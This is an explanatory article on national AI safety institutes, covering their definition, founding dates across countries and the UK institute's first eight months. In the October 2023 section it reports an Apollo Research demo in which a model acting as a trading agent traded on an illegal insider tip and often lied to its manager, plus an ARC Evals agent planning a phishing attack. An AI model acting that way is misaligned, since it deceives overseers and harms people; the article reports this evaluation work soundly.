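# Founding a national AI safety institute: early milestones, recruitment and legal framework

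## What a national AI safety institute is

A national AI safety institute is a technical government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Governments wanted these institutes because most testing of the most capable systems took place inside the companies that built them, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. The UK government raised this problem in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of its institute.

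The first two institutes have both changed their names. The UK institute is now the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the institute's current name and describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems.

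### Frontier models, evaluations and pre-deployment testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was one in October 2026, when the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the UK institute was testing it, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Which models qualify changes as new ones are released, and the UK government acknowledged in 2023 that people dispute the term. It also extended its institute's remit beyond frontier models to narrow systems (those designed for one task) with a high potential for harm.

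An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Security Institute used one to compare the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with that of models that companies keep closed. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No model passes or fails this comparison. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. It also warned that evaluations might not reveal all of a model's capabilities, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

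Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model. A developer that learns of a dangerous capability at this stage can add safeguards before the public gets the model. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) mentions an early case in which Anthropic worked with the UK institute on a safety evaluation of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024. The US institute also received the results.

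### Bletchley and Seoul

Two summits spread the idea from Britain to other governments. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the UK and the US launched their institutes and the countries present agreed to a joint scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that set up an international network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some signatories, including Australia, Germany and Italy, had no institute then and committed only to helping develop the network. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) credits Bletchley with the institutes of seven jurisdictions, including the EU. This overstates the summit's role in the EU, where lawmakers had been designing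 an AI authority since 2021. The paper also notes that no African country hosted an institute when it was written. A year earlier, Araujo and colleagues had observed that every existing institute belonged to a high-income country.

### The 2024 definition

The most useful definition comes from Araujo and colleagues, who compared the British, American and Japanese institutes in October 2024 and called them the "first wave". All three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI. They had no general responsibility for AI policy and no regulatory powers.

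The same paper assigns the institutes three functions: research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations at the centre of each. The British and American institutes' research is mostly empirical work on how to test models and reduce their risks, including work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. For standards, staff turn what they learn into procedures that others can repeat. NIST, for instance, is taking comments until February 2027 on the US institute's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Cooperation means passing findings between governments, companies and scientists. The UK institute, for example, housed the secretariat for the scientific report agreed at Bletchley and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

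Even the first-wave institutes fit this description only loosely. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use tests from elsewhere. Araujo and colleagues called their account a simplified snapshot, and at the time only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

The UK's AI Security Institute still fits the definition two years later. In its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), staff offer expertise for industry standards and say they do not want to mandate requirements. Canada's institute, about which almost nothing was public in 2024, and South Korea's, which came later, have both run joint tests with Singapore's, so they fit the definition on evaluation and cooperation.

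The US institute passes the 2024 test on form but only partly on mandate. It remains a technical government body that works through voluntary agreements and standards. It also still tests models before release, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the institute's mandate now extends well beyond safety. NIST also expects it to assess adversaries' systems, track international competition and guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) put the diffusion and adoption of AI through the US economy first among its focus areas.

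Institutes are therefore hard to count. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one. They link to the UK government's announcement of the Seoul network, so the figure seems to count signatories, some of which had no institute when they signed.

### Regulators, national AI offices and standards bodies

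Three other kinds of public body do neighbouring work, and governments often discuss them in the same breath as an institute.

A regulator enforces binding rules and can punish a company that breaks them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that the UK institute cannot even compel a company to hand over a model. Araujo and colleagues think this has mostly helped, because an institute without coercive powers avoids much of the procedure and political conflict that come with them, and companies find it easier to cooperate. They also report concerns that officials who depend on companies' goodwill may be too lenient with them, and that a working voluntary arrangement may weaken support for real regulation. Putting the technical experts inside the regulator might also produce sounder rules.

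Events in autumn 2026 gave the critics some support. The UK institute stated in a September letter that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The same month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had examined them. By mid-October, Narayan had announced access to the latest generation of models after weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* recounts. In the meantime, British testers had no legal remedy and needed the consent of the companies and, if the reports were right, of the US government.

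A national AI office coordinates a country's AI strategy and promotes adoption, with or without a testing role. The British government made this distinction when it founded its institute. The institute inherited the safety research of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, while civil servants elsewhere in the department continued to look for new uses for AI in public services. Araujo and colleagues defend the split, arguing that AI policy as a whole is too large for one small team and that keeping up with frontier AI requires a small team of specialists.

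Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publish technical rules that many parties have agreed on. They tend to work slowly because they have to consult widely. An institute can supply them with tested methods, but developing a method and getting it adopted as an official standard are separate jobs. In Britain, the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, does the second job. In America, both jobs are done within NIST, since the US institute is part of that agency and works with other NIST staff on voluntary standards.

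### Two hard cases: the EU AI Office and Singapore

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, tests models and also enforces a law, the AI Act. Its powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, or if the EU's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access.

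The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. No first-wave institute has comparable powers. But the procedure begins with paperwork and moves to testing only if something looks wrong, whereas the UK institute routinely tests leading models. The office's first formal step, in late August 2026, was a round of information requests, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary tool that can lead to an evaluation.

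The office is also responsible for promoting AI adoption, as a national AI office would be. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for innovation and policy coordination, one for health and life science and one for AI safety. Just over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff work in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph considers the office badly understaffed for its legal duties. The AI Office as a whole is not a safety institute under the 2024 definition, because it has regulatory powers and a broad mandate. It still seems sensible to regard it as a regulator that contains an institute, since its safety unit does much of an institute's work and the office represents the EU in the international network.

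Singapore raises the opposite difficulty, because its government gave the title to an existing organisation. The Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, dates from June 2022. A grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million) funds its research into "trust technologies", which include tools for sharing data safely as well as AI safety. On 22 May 2024, the day after leaders signed the Seoul declaration, the government designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute, as announced in NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). That autumn, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether anything besides the name had changed.

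There is now more evidence that the Singapore AI Safety Institute does the work of a safety institute. Its *About Us* describes joint work with Japan's institute on translating safety benchmarks, with Canada's on whether AI models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages, and with South Korea's on data leaks by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

Singapore's institute has a more unusual form, in which researchers at a university centre do the technical work and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government board, sets baseline policy and deals with foreign counterparts. IMDA (2024) calls itself a regulator, and it does license media and telecoms businesses, but its described role in the institute is limited to policy, partnership and diplomacy and doesn't include enforcement against model developers. Singapore therefore fits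 the definition only if one counts the centre and IMDA together, because the centre is not a government body and IMDA's remit is far too broad.

### The objection that institutes duplicate other agencies

Since a research centre founded for another purpose can be designated a safety institute, a government may not need to create a new body. Araujo and colleagues take this objection seriously. Standards organisations already have their own procedures and legitimacy, and the United Nations represents far more countries than the network does. Overlap can occur even within a single agency. In 2024 NIST, which housed the US institute, had a separate programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI that also planned to evaluate models. Institutes may also duplicate one another. Most run general tests that have nothing to do with their own country, so each additional institute probably adds less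 than the one before.

The UK government said in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national-security matters, because such tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". To find out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, for example, testers need to know which steps are difficult, and a state has good reason not to share that knowledge with a company or university.

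This is a strong argument for testing by government but a weaker one for a new institute, since existing defence and intelligence agencies hold most of the sensitive knowledge. The US institute leads only unclassified evaluations, and works with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments. The UK institute also draws on the defence and national security community for this part of its work. A separate institute gives people who understand frontier models a place to work with both the developers and those agencies. The UK institute also publishes its methods and shares testing tools with outside researchers, which an intelligence service would find harder to do even if it hired such people.

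Araujo and colleagues suggest that countries specialise to avoid duplicating each other's work. Japan and the Netherlands, which are part of the chip supply chain, might concentrate on the governance of computing power, and small countries might share a regional institute. Singapore has partly specialised by concentrating on failures that appear only in languages other than English, which British and American testers have less reason to look for. Araujo and colleagues add that some overlap is worthwhile because a second team may catch what the first one missed.

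## Which date counts as the founding

At least five dates could count as the founding of a government's AI safety institute. One is the political commitment, when a leader promises an institute or signs a declaration that points towards one. Another is the public announcement, when the government names the institute and describes its job. The others are the first funding, the day a head takes up the post, and the first evaluation or other technical output, such as a testing guide.

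Governments do not take these steps in a fixed order. Britain had funding and a chair before it had an institute, and Singapore had funded its research centre almost two years before making it the country's AI safety institute. "The first six months" can therefore mean quite different periods, even for a single institute.

| Country | Political commitment | Announcement or launch | First money | Head in post | First technical output |
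|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | April 2023 (taskforce) | 2 November 2023 | April 2023 (taskforce) | June 2023 (chair) | February 2024 |
| US | | 1 November 2023 | 2024 | 7 February 2024 | July 2024 |
| Japan | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | | 14 February 2024 | September 2024 |
| Singapore | 21 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | June 2022 (research centre) | | November 2024 |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | 7 April 2024 | | |
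| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | | November 2024 | |
| France | 21 May 2024 | 31 January 2025 | | | |
| India | | 30 January 2025 | | | |
| Australia | 21 May 2024 | 25 November 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 | |
| Malaysia | | December 2024 (national AI office only) | | | |
| Germany | 21 May 2024 | 8 June 2026 (decision), 31 August 2026 (start) | | | |

A step with a blank cell may still have happened. The money dates show when funding was promised or budgeted, because governments rarely publish the date of a first payment. The commitment dated 21 May 2024 is the Seoul declaration, which is only weak evidence of a promise to found an institute. Malaysia's entry should not count as a founding date, because a national AI office does not necessarily test models.

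The technical outputs also differ in kind. The British institute published early findings from its own model tests. The American institute published draft guidance for developers on preventing misuse, and the Japanese institute published a guide to evaluating AI systems. The Singaporean institute conducted a joint test with the British and American institutes.

### Britain: a launch with a team in place

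The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives the launch date as 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. By then, according to the same press release, the government had spent four months building a team that could evaluate frontier models. The institute was the Frontier AI Taskforce, renamed and made permanent. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had chaired the taskforce since mid-June, remained chair, and the taskforce's external advisory board also moved to the institute.

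An even earlier possible founding date is April 2023, when, according to Araujo and colleagues, the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce began with about £100 million and was renamed in September. If we count from the April announcement, Britain's first six months ended in October 2023, before the institute existed. They ended in mid-December 2023 if we count from Hogarth's appointment, and in early May 2024 if we count from the institute's launch.

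Only the last of these periods includes the first published findings, from February 2024. They came more than nine months after the funding, nearly eight months after the chair's appointment and just over three months after the institute's launch. Three months is an accurate count from the launch, but a poor target for a government starting without a team.

### The United States: an announcement without a director

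Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November 2023, before it had a director. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, 14 weeks later, on 7 February 2024. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been a special assistant to the president for economic policy. The institute's chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was already NIST's chief adviser on AI.

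Even the host agency was unclear about whether the institute existed yet. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* uses both tenses in one paragraph: the institute "will be established" at NIST and "was established" under NIST at President Biden's direction.

The institute published its strategy on 21 May 2024, 202 days (more than six and a half months) after the announcement but only 104 days after Kelly's appointment. The US institute therefore had a strategy within six months only if the count starts from her appointment. That starting date seems fairer for judging Kelly, who could hardly have written a strategy before she had the job, but the announcement is a fairer starting point for measuring how long the US government took, since choosing a director was part of its task.

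### Australia: eighteen months or six

Australia signed the Seoul declaration on 21 May 2024, announced its institute 18 months later, on 25 November 2025, and had a head in May 2026. The institute therefore took about two years to get a head if counted from the declaration, or five to six months if counted from the announcement.

The Australian government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* describes a body that the government is setting up, with many tasks, including technical assessments, published research, work with regulators and advice on where laws need updating. Counting from November 2025 therefore measures how long officials took to turn a plan into an organisation, and counting from May 2024 adds the time ministers took to decide that they wanted one.

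Australia was slower than the United States on either count, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which count is used. Two years, compared with 14 weeks in the United States, looks like neglect, while five or six months could reflect an ordinary difference in how the two civil services recruit.

### Japan

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said in December 2023 that Japan would set up an AI safety institute, and it opened about eight weeks later, on 14 February 2024. The economy ministry's notice, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), named Akiko Murakami as director the same day. The institute was to examine methods for evaluating AI safety. The government placed it inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, so it did not have to create a new organisation.

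By the table's dates, Japan was the fastest of the eleven to go from promising an institute to having one with a head, except for Singapore, which renamed a centre that was already running. But in a May 2025 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) listed as current the posts that its head, Murakami, held at the insurer Sompo Japan and its parent company, including group chief data officer. "Head in post" may therefore mean a part-time head, so the date alone does not show how much leadership an institute had.

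The organisation around her grew more slowly, and little of its coordinating structure existed on the launch date. In June 2024, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) presented an executive team of Murakami and two deputies, one of whom, Kenji Hiramoto, was also secretary general. Some ministries took part only on an ad hoc basis. A year later the structure covered 12 ministries and five research and technical organisations, according to a July 2025 presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee under the director assesses its projects.

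### Canada and South Korea

Canada's first step was to promise C$50 million for an institute on 7 April 2024, six weeks before the Seoul summit, as part of a larger package for AI. It also agreed a partnership with Britain on the science of AI safety, which the two governments published on 20 May. Little more became public before the autumn, though Araujo and colleagues already counted Canada among the seven jurisdictions that had something like an institute.

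François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024, and his department houses it. Some of its research goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds and connects scientists, and some through the National Research Council, the government's laboratory network. Canada took seven months to get from funding to launch, about as long as Britain, but Britain spent much of that time publicly building a team.

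At the Seoul summit, which South Korea hosted, President Yoon Suk Yeol said the country would pursue its own institute. The institute opened a little over six months later, on 27 November 2024, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. Its first director was Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. As in Japan, the institute, its host organisation and its director were in place at almost the same time, and an existing organisation supplied the offices and administration.

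### France and India

France's founding date depends on which body one counts. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues already listed an AI Evaluation Center for France, and thought that the country's interest in innovation might lead to a second type of institute. On 31 January 2025 the government announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), which brings together existing public organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. The later date is better for comparison with other national institutes because INESIA has the national remit for evaluation, although some of its members' technical work is much older.

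India announced its institute a day earlier, on 30 January 2025. The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described a hub-and-spoke arrangement in which universities and other research organisations share the work. Each partner can start at a different time, so a single opening day is hard to identify. India had not signed the Seoul declaration, so a comparison that starts with the declaration leaves India out. According to Araujo and colleagues, Indian participants in the debate before the announcement were thinking at least as much about health, education and agriculture as about safety.

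### Germany

Germany has the widest spread of dates. When Britain launched its institute in 2023, the German government said in the press release that it was "interestedly taking notice". It endorsed the Seoul statement in May 2024. The National Security Council, a body of ministers chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, did not decide to found a German institute until 8 June 2026.

Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have added urgency. It had found security flaws in various programs, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government at first had no access to it. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reports that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted world-class experts who could quickly test models like Mythos and advise the government on them. He named the British institute as an example to follow.

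The council gave the institute three main tasks:

- analyse what advanced models can do and what risks they carry
- exchange findings with similar institutes abroad
- work with international partners towards common standards

The stated goal was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the August announcement widened the remit to include the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, and the transfer of security findings to business and civil society. It describes the unsettled scope as a real drawback, because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model will want to know what the institute may later become.

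In its first phase the institute is "virtual", meaning that it draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, which here means protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency covers safety, which concerns unintended failures. finanzen.at's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) gives the examples of a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour. These failures are quite different from the British institute's main concerns. Pralle and colleagues describe German proposals for a remit that would include chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of human control over AI.

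The institute will have no regulatory powers, but both agencies at its core do. The Network Agency has the central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the agencies and keep developers' confidential information from them, which would be difficult while the institute consists of those two agencies.

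Even the opening date is uncertain. A spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly said in early August 2026 that the institute's core was already operating. The interior and digital ministries announced the start on 31 August, and the press used that date, for instance in Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). There was no ceremony. The announcement settled the name, AISI Deutschland, and put the first phase in Berlin, close to the ministries the institute will advise.

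The institute still lacks much of what would make it a separate organisation. On 27 October 2026, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. Its legal form is also undecided. Saarland and Bavaria campaigned to host it, and Saarland intends to try again for the second phase. mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung* reported in October that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about the Mythos model but had not run its own tests on it.

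Germany took more than two years to get from the Seoul statement to a decision, six months longer than Australia took to reach an announcement. Germany then took only 12 weeks from the decision to an official start, while Australia took five or six months from the announcement to naming a head. Germany was faster in this second stage because it used two existing agencies, and its start date, unlike Australia's later date, does not mark the naming of a head.

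The same ambiguity affects any judgement of Germany's progress. The institute's first six months end on 8 December 2026 if counted from the council's decision, but on 28 February 2027 if counted from the official start. In December, a critic could correctly say that the first half-year is over, and an official could just as correctly reply that it is barely half over.

### Choosing a date for each comparison

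The commitment date is useful for questions about political will. Among the Seoul signatories without an institute at the time, South Korea launched one in about six months and France in eight, Australia announced one in 18, and Germany reached a decision in just over 24. This ranking probably reflects the governments' priorities to some degree. It would be unfair, though, to accuse the slower ones of breaking a promise, because the declaration required so little of them.

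The announcement is the most practical date for tracing how the idea spread, because governments publicise it. But governments also choose when to make it. Britain launched its institute on the last day of a summit it was hosting, Singapore designated its centre the day after the Seoul declaration, and France announced INESIA ten days before leaders met in Paris. Araujo and colleagues had already noted similar announcements around the first two summits. A difference of a few weeks between two announcements may therefore reflect only the diplomatic calendar.

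The funding date is the right starting point for assessing what a government got for its spending. It works best where the money was for the institute alone. Singapore's grant covered more than AI safety, so counting the whole grant as spending on the institute's safety work would overstate what that work cost.

The head's arrival is usually the best date from which to judge the first six months of an institute's own work, because from then on someone can hire people, negotiate with developers and answer for delays. The date is harder to apply in some cases. Japan's director kept another job, Britain's first leader was a chair, and Germany's core agencies began work without the ministries naming a director in the reported announcement. In a case like Germany's, the day staff began work on the new remit is a reasonable substitute if the institute is compared only with others that borrowed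 their first staff.

The first technical output works better as an end point than as a founding date. For the three oldest institutes, the choice of starting date reverses the order in which they rank by speed. Britain took a little over three months from launch or announcement to first output, Japan seven and the United States nearly nine. Counted from the head's arrival, the United States took five and a half months, Japan seven and Britain nearly eight. Neither ranking shows which institute did best, because the British output reported tests of actual models, while the other two were guidance documents, which a new team can write without access to any model.

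## The UK's first eight months, report by report

The UK institute has left the most detailed running record of a founding. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, reasoning that good start-ups send their investors regular updates. *Our First Year*, a review by the director, Ilott, and the chief technology officer, Leung, followed in November 2024. All five are the organisation's own accounts, and they doubled as job advertisements, as each invites readers to apply.

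| Published | Stated age | Technical researchers | Years of frontier AI experience | Partners | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | 11 weeks | | over 50 | 4 | |
| 30 October 2023 | 18 weeks | | 150 | 11 | Demonstrations ready for the Bletchley summit |
| 5 February 2024 | almost 8 months | 23 | 168 | over 20 | Pre-deployment testing begun |
| 20 May 2024 | nearly a year | over 30 | | | First results from a dedicated testing exercise |
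| November 2024 | one year | | | | 16 models evaluated |

A blank cell means the account gives no figure. The authors changed what they counted as the organisation grew, so no measure appears in all five accounts. They also used different starting dates. Hogarth counted from his arrival in June 2023, while Ilott and Leung counted their "first year" from the institute's launch that November. Their review appeared in month 17 by Hogarth's count.

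### September 2023: a board, recruits, partners and a name

When Hogarth arrived, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported an advisory board, a growing research team, a first set of partner organisations and a new name.

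The board had seven members. Two were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three members came from the national security side of government, among them Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Another member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a practising doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The board's vice-chair was Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the coming summit.

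Although a government can assemble a board quickly and a board does no testing, this one had practical uses. Its security members presumably helped the new team reach the experts it would need for tests on weapons and hacking. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that the board was also how the government got to know Bengio, whom it later chose to chair the Bletchley scientific report.

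The research team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety non-profits. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge came to help scope the research programme before the summit. The team's partners supplied skills it did not yet have. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether unreleased models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on hacking risks. The Center for AI Safety offered links to the wider research community, and the Collective Intelligence Project seconded its two co-founders to develop tests of social effects.

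The Foundation Model Taskforce also changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Hogarth explained by pointing to the size of the risks at the frontier. The new name did not immediately make the taskforce's purpose clear. Two weeks later, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to help the taskforce "build" safe frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary answers. The taskforce's stated job was to evaluate models that companies had built.

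### October 2023: the summit as a deadline

The second report, Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), came out two days before the Bletchley summit. He announced that the research team had tripled its capacity and that the taskforce now had 11 partners. One of the newest was Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people using them. He also reported that companies had pledged access to their models and that a supercomputer was planned for Bristol, though the taskforce could not yet fully use either.

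The main product was a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the first day of the summit. They covered misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In a paper published three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described several of them:

- Specialists at Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and scored language models on each one against expert performance. They judged that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks.
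- In-house researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.
- Another in-house test asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents who liked French and history, and 13% of the time to one with the same interests and less affluent parents.
- Apollo Research set up a model as a trading agent at a fictional company, put it under pressure and gave it an illegal insider tip. The agent bought the stock 70% of the time, and often lied when its manager asked whether it had known.

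These results are interesting but rest on limited evidence. In the cyber exercise, experts estimated how much a model would help novices, but no novices were tested, with or without a model. The institute warned that Apollo's scenario was a single example and did not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use. Some of the material came from work that partners had done independently of the taskforce, such as an ARC Evals study in which an agent planned a phishing attack and wrote the email but could not finish setting up an account to send it from.

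The institute acknowledged this in February, writing that the purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to give a broad audience a picture of the field. Officials had already made a similar admission in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken six days after the summit. Mian called the event "an important milestone" and conceded that much of the work had not gone through peer review. When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the institute was fully up and running, he first replied that in many ways it was, but when pressed he said it was not fully operational.

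The team could not move the date of the summit, although its own government had chosen it. The deadline clearly sped up recruitment. In September Hogarth appealed for applicants by pointing out that the summit was only eight weeks away and calling this a critical moment to influence AI safety. The team's combined experience then grew by 100 years in less than eight weeks, compared with 18 years over the following three months. The deadline also seems to have hastened the partnerships, several of which Hogarth described as work for the run-up to the summit. Mian told the MPs that the team had not tried to do everything in-house, which would hardly have been possible in the time.

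The taskforce's first research had to suit a ten-minute slot in front of ministers. This favoured striking examples over careful studies with control groups, which take longer and often find less. The deadline also led the taskforce to present its work before publishing it. Ministers and company executives saw the demonstrations on 1 November. When Butler asked whether her committee could have them too, Mian said he would come back with an answer. The institute published its summaries on 9 February.

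Hogarth later credited the evidence shown at the summit with persuading nine companies to let governments test their next models, and the prime minister to turn the taskforce into a longer-lasting institute. The timing counts against the second claim, because Rishi Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the demonstrations, and the UK government published the institute's founding paper alongside the summit. The first claim is more plausible, but three of the companies had already promised access in June. The demonstrations probably showed sceptical visitors that a government team could do technical work at all, which was useful for an organisation about to ask companies for unreleased models.

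### February 2024: testing begins and two recruits move on

The third report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), was the first that was not soon followed by a summit or an international meeting. It has the most information about staff, including the first headcount, 23 technical researchers, and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The partner network had grown to more than 20 organisations. The institute had begun pre-deployment testing and would concentrate on misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of developers' safeguards.

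Two well-known people had left or changed role. Krueger returned to academia and advocacy after six months, which was close to the original plan, since Hogarth had introduced him in September as someone who would help before the summit. It is less clear why Rumman Chowdhury's role changed. She was an expert on the social harms of AI and ran a non-profit, Humane Intelligence, when Hogarth announced her arrival on 30 October. By 5 February she and the institute had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could concentrate on other projects. Hogarth gave no other reason, but he said that the institute had used the months after the summit to focus the team on a core research and engineering plan, which suggests that some of the autumn's roles no longer fitted.

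The report gives new appointments more prominence than departures. Its opening list of announcements includes two new research directors, Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, while the departures appear in the middle of a later paragraph. Together, the headlines of the October and February reports mention four senior arrivals and no departures.

Recruits were also announced before they started work. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he did not start until April. He stayed about two years. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls it his favourite job to date and says he is leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit for alignment research. Others have stayed longer. The AI Security Institute's staff page lists Hogarth as chair, Leung as vice-chair and Summerfield as a research director. The loss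 of two early recruits in the first eight months therefore did not start a general exodus.

### Years of experience as a measure of progress

Hogarth chose to measure the total years that members of the research team had spent working on frontier AI. The total started at three, all of them Rajkumar's, and rose to 50, then 150, then 168.

He gave the measure more weight in each report through February. In September he wrote only that if this was the metric for the state's ability in frontier AI, the taskforce had raised it more than tenfold. In October he wrote that he had promised in the first report, September's, to hold the taskforce accountable by it, which is a stronger commitment than that report contains. In February he called it the "core KPI" (key performance indicator). In May he dropped it, giving no figure and reporting the number of researchers instead.

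There was a reasonable case for measuring the team by experience rather than headcount. After 11 weeks the taskforce had no output to count, and Hogarth thought his hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government. A headcount would have given a new graduate the same weight as someone who had run a laboratory team. Senior recruits also make later recruitment easier. In July 2023 one candidate told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving", whom they recruited seven months later.

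An outsider who added up people's CVs to check the total would have to decide what counts as frontier AI experience, because Hogarth never defined it. Rajkumar's three years must include research from before he finished his doctorate. Gal kept his university job, and it is unclear from the reports whether a part-time researcher counted in full. Such figures can also vary for the same person. In February 2024 Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, and eight months later, in October, Irving wrote of ten years in AI and machine learning.

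The total also changes for reasons other than progress. If nobody leaves and someone keeps the count up to date, a team of about 20 people gains around five years every three months. Hiring one professor with 20 years' experience would have raised the total by more than it rose between November and January. A microbiologist who wrote the questions for a test on biological weapons might add nothing, although the test could not happen without her. The total also left out the civil servants who negotiated with companies and organised the summit, though Hogarth thought that building their team had been as important as building the technical one.

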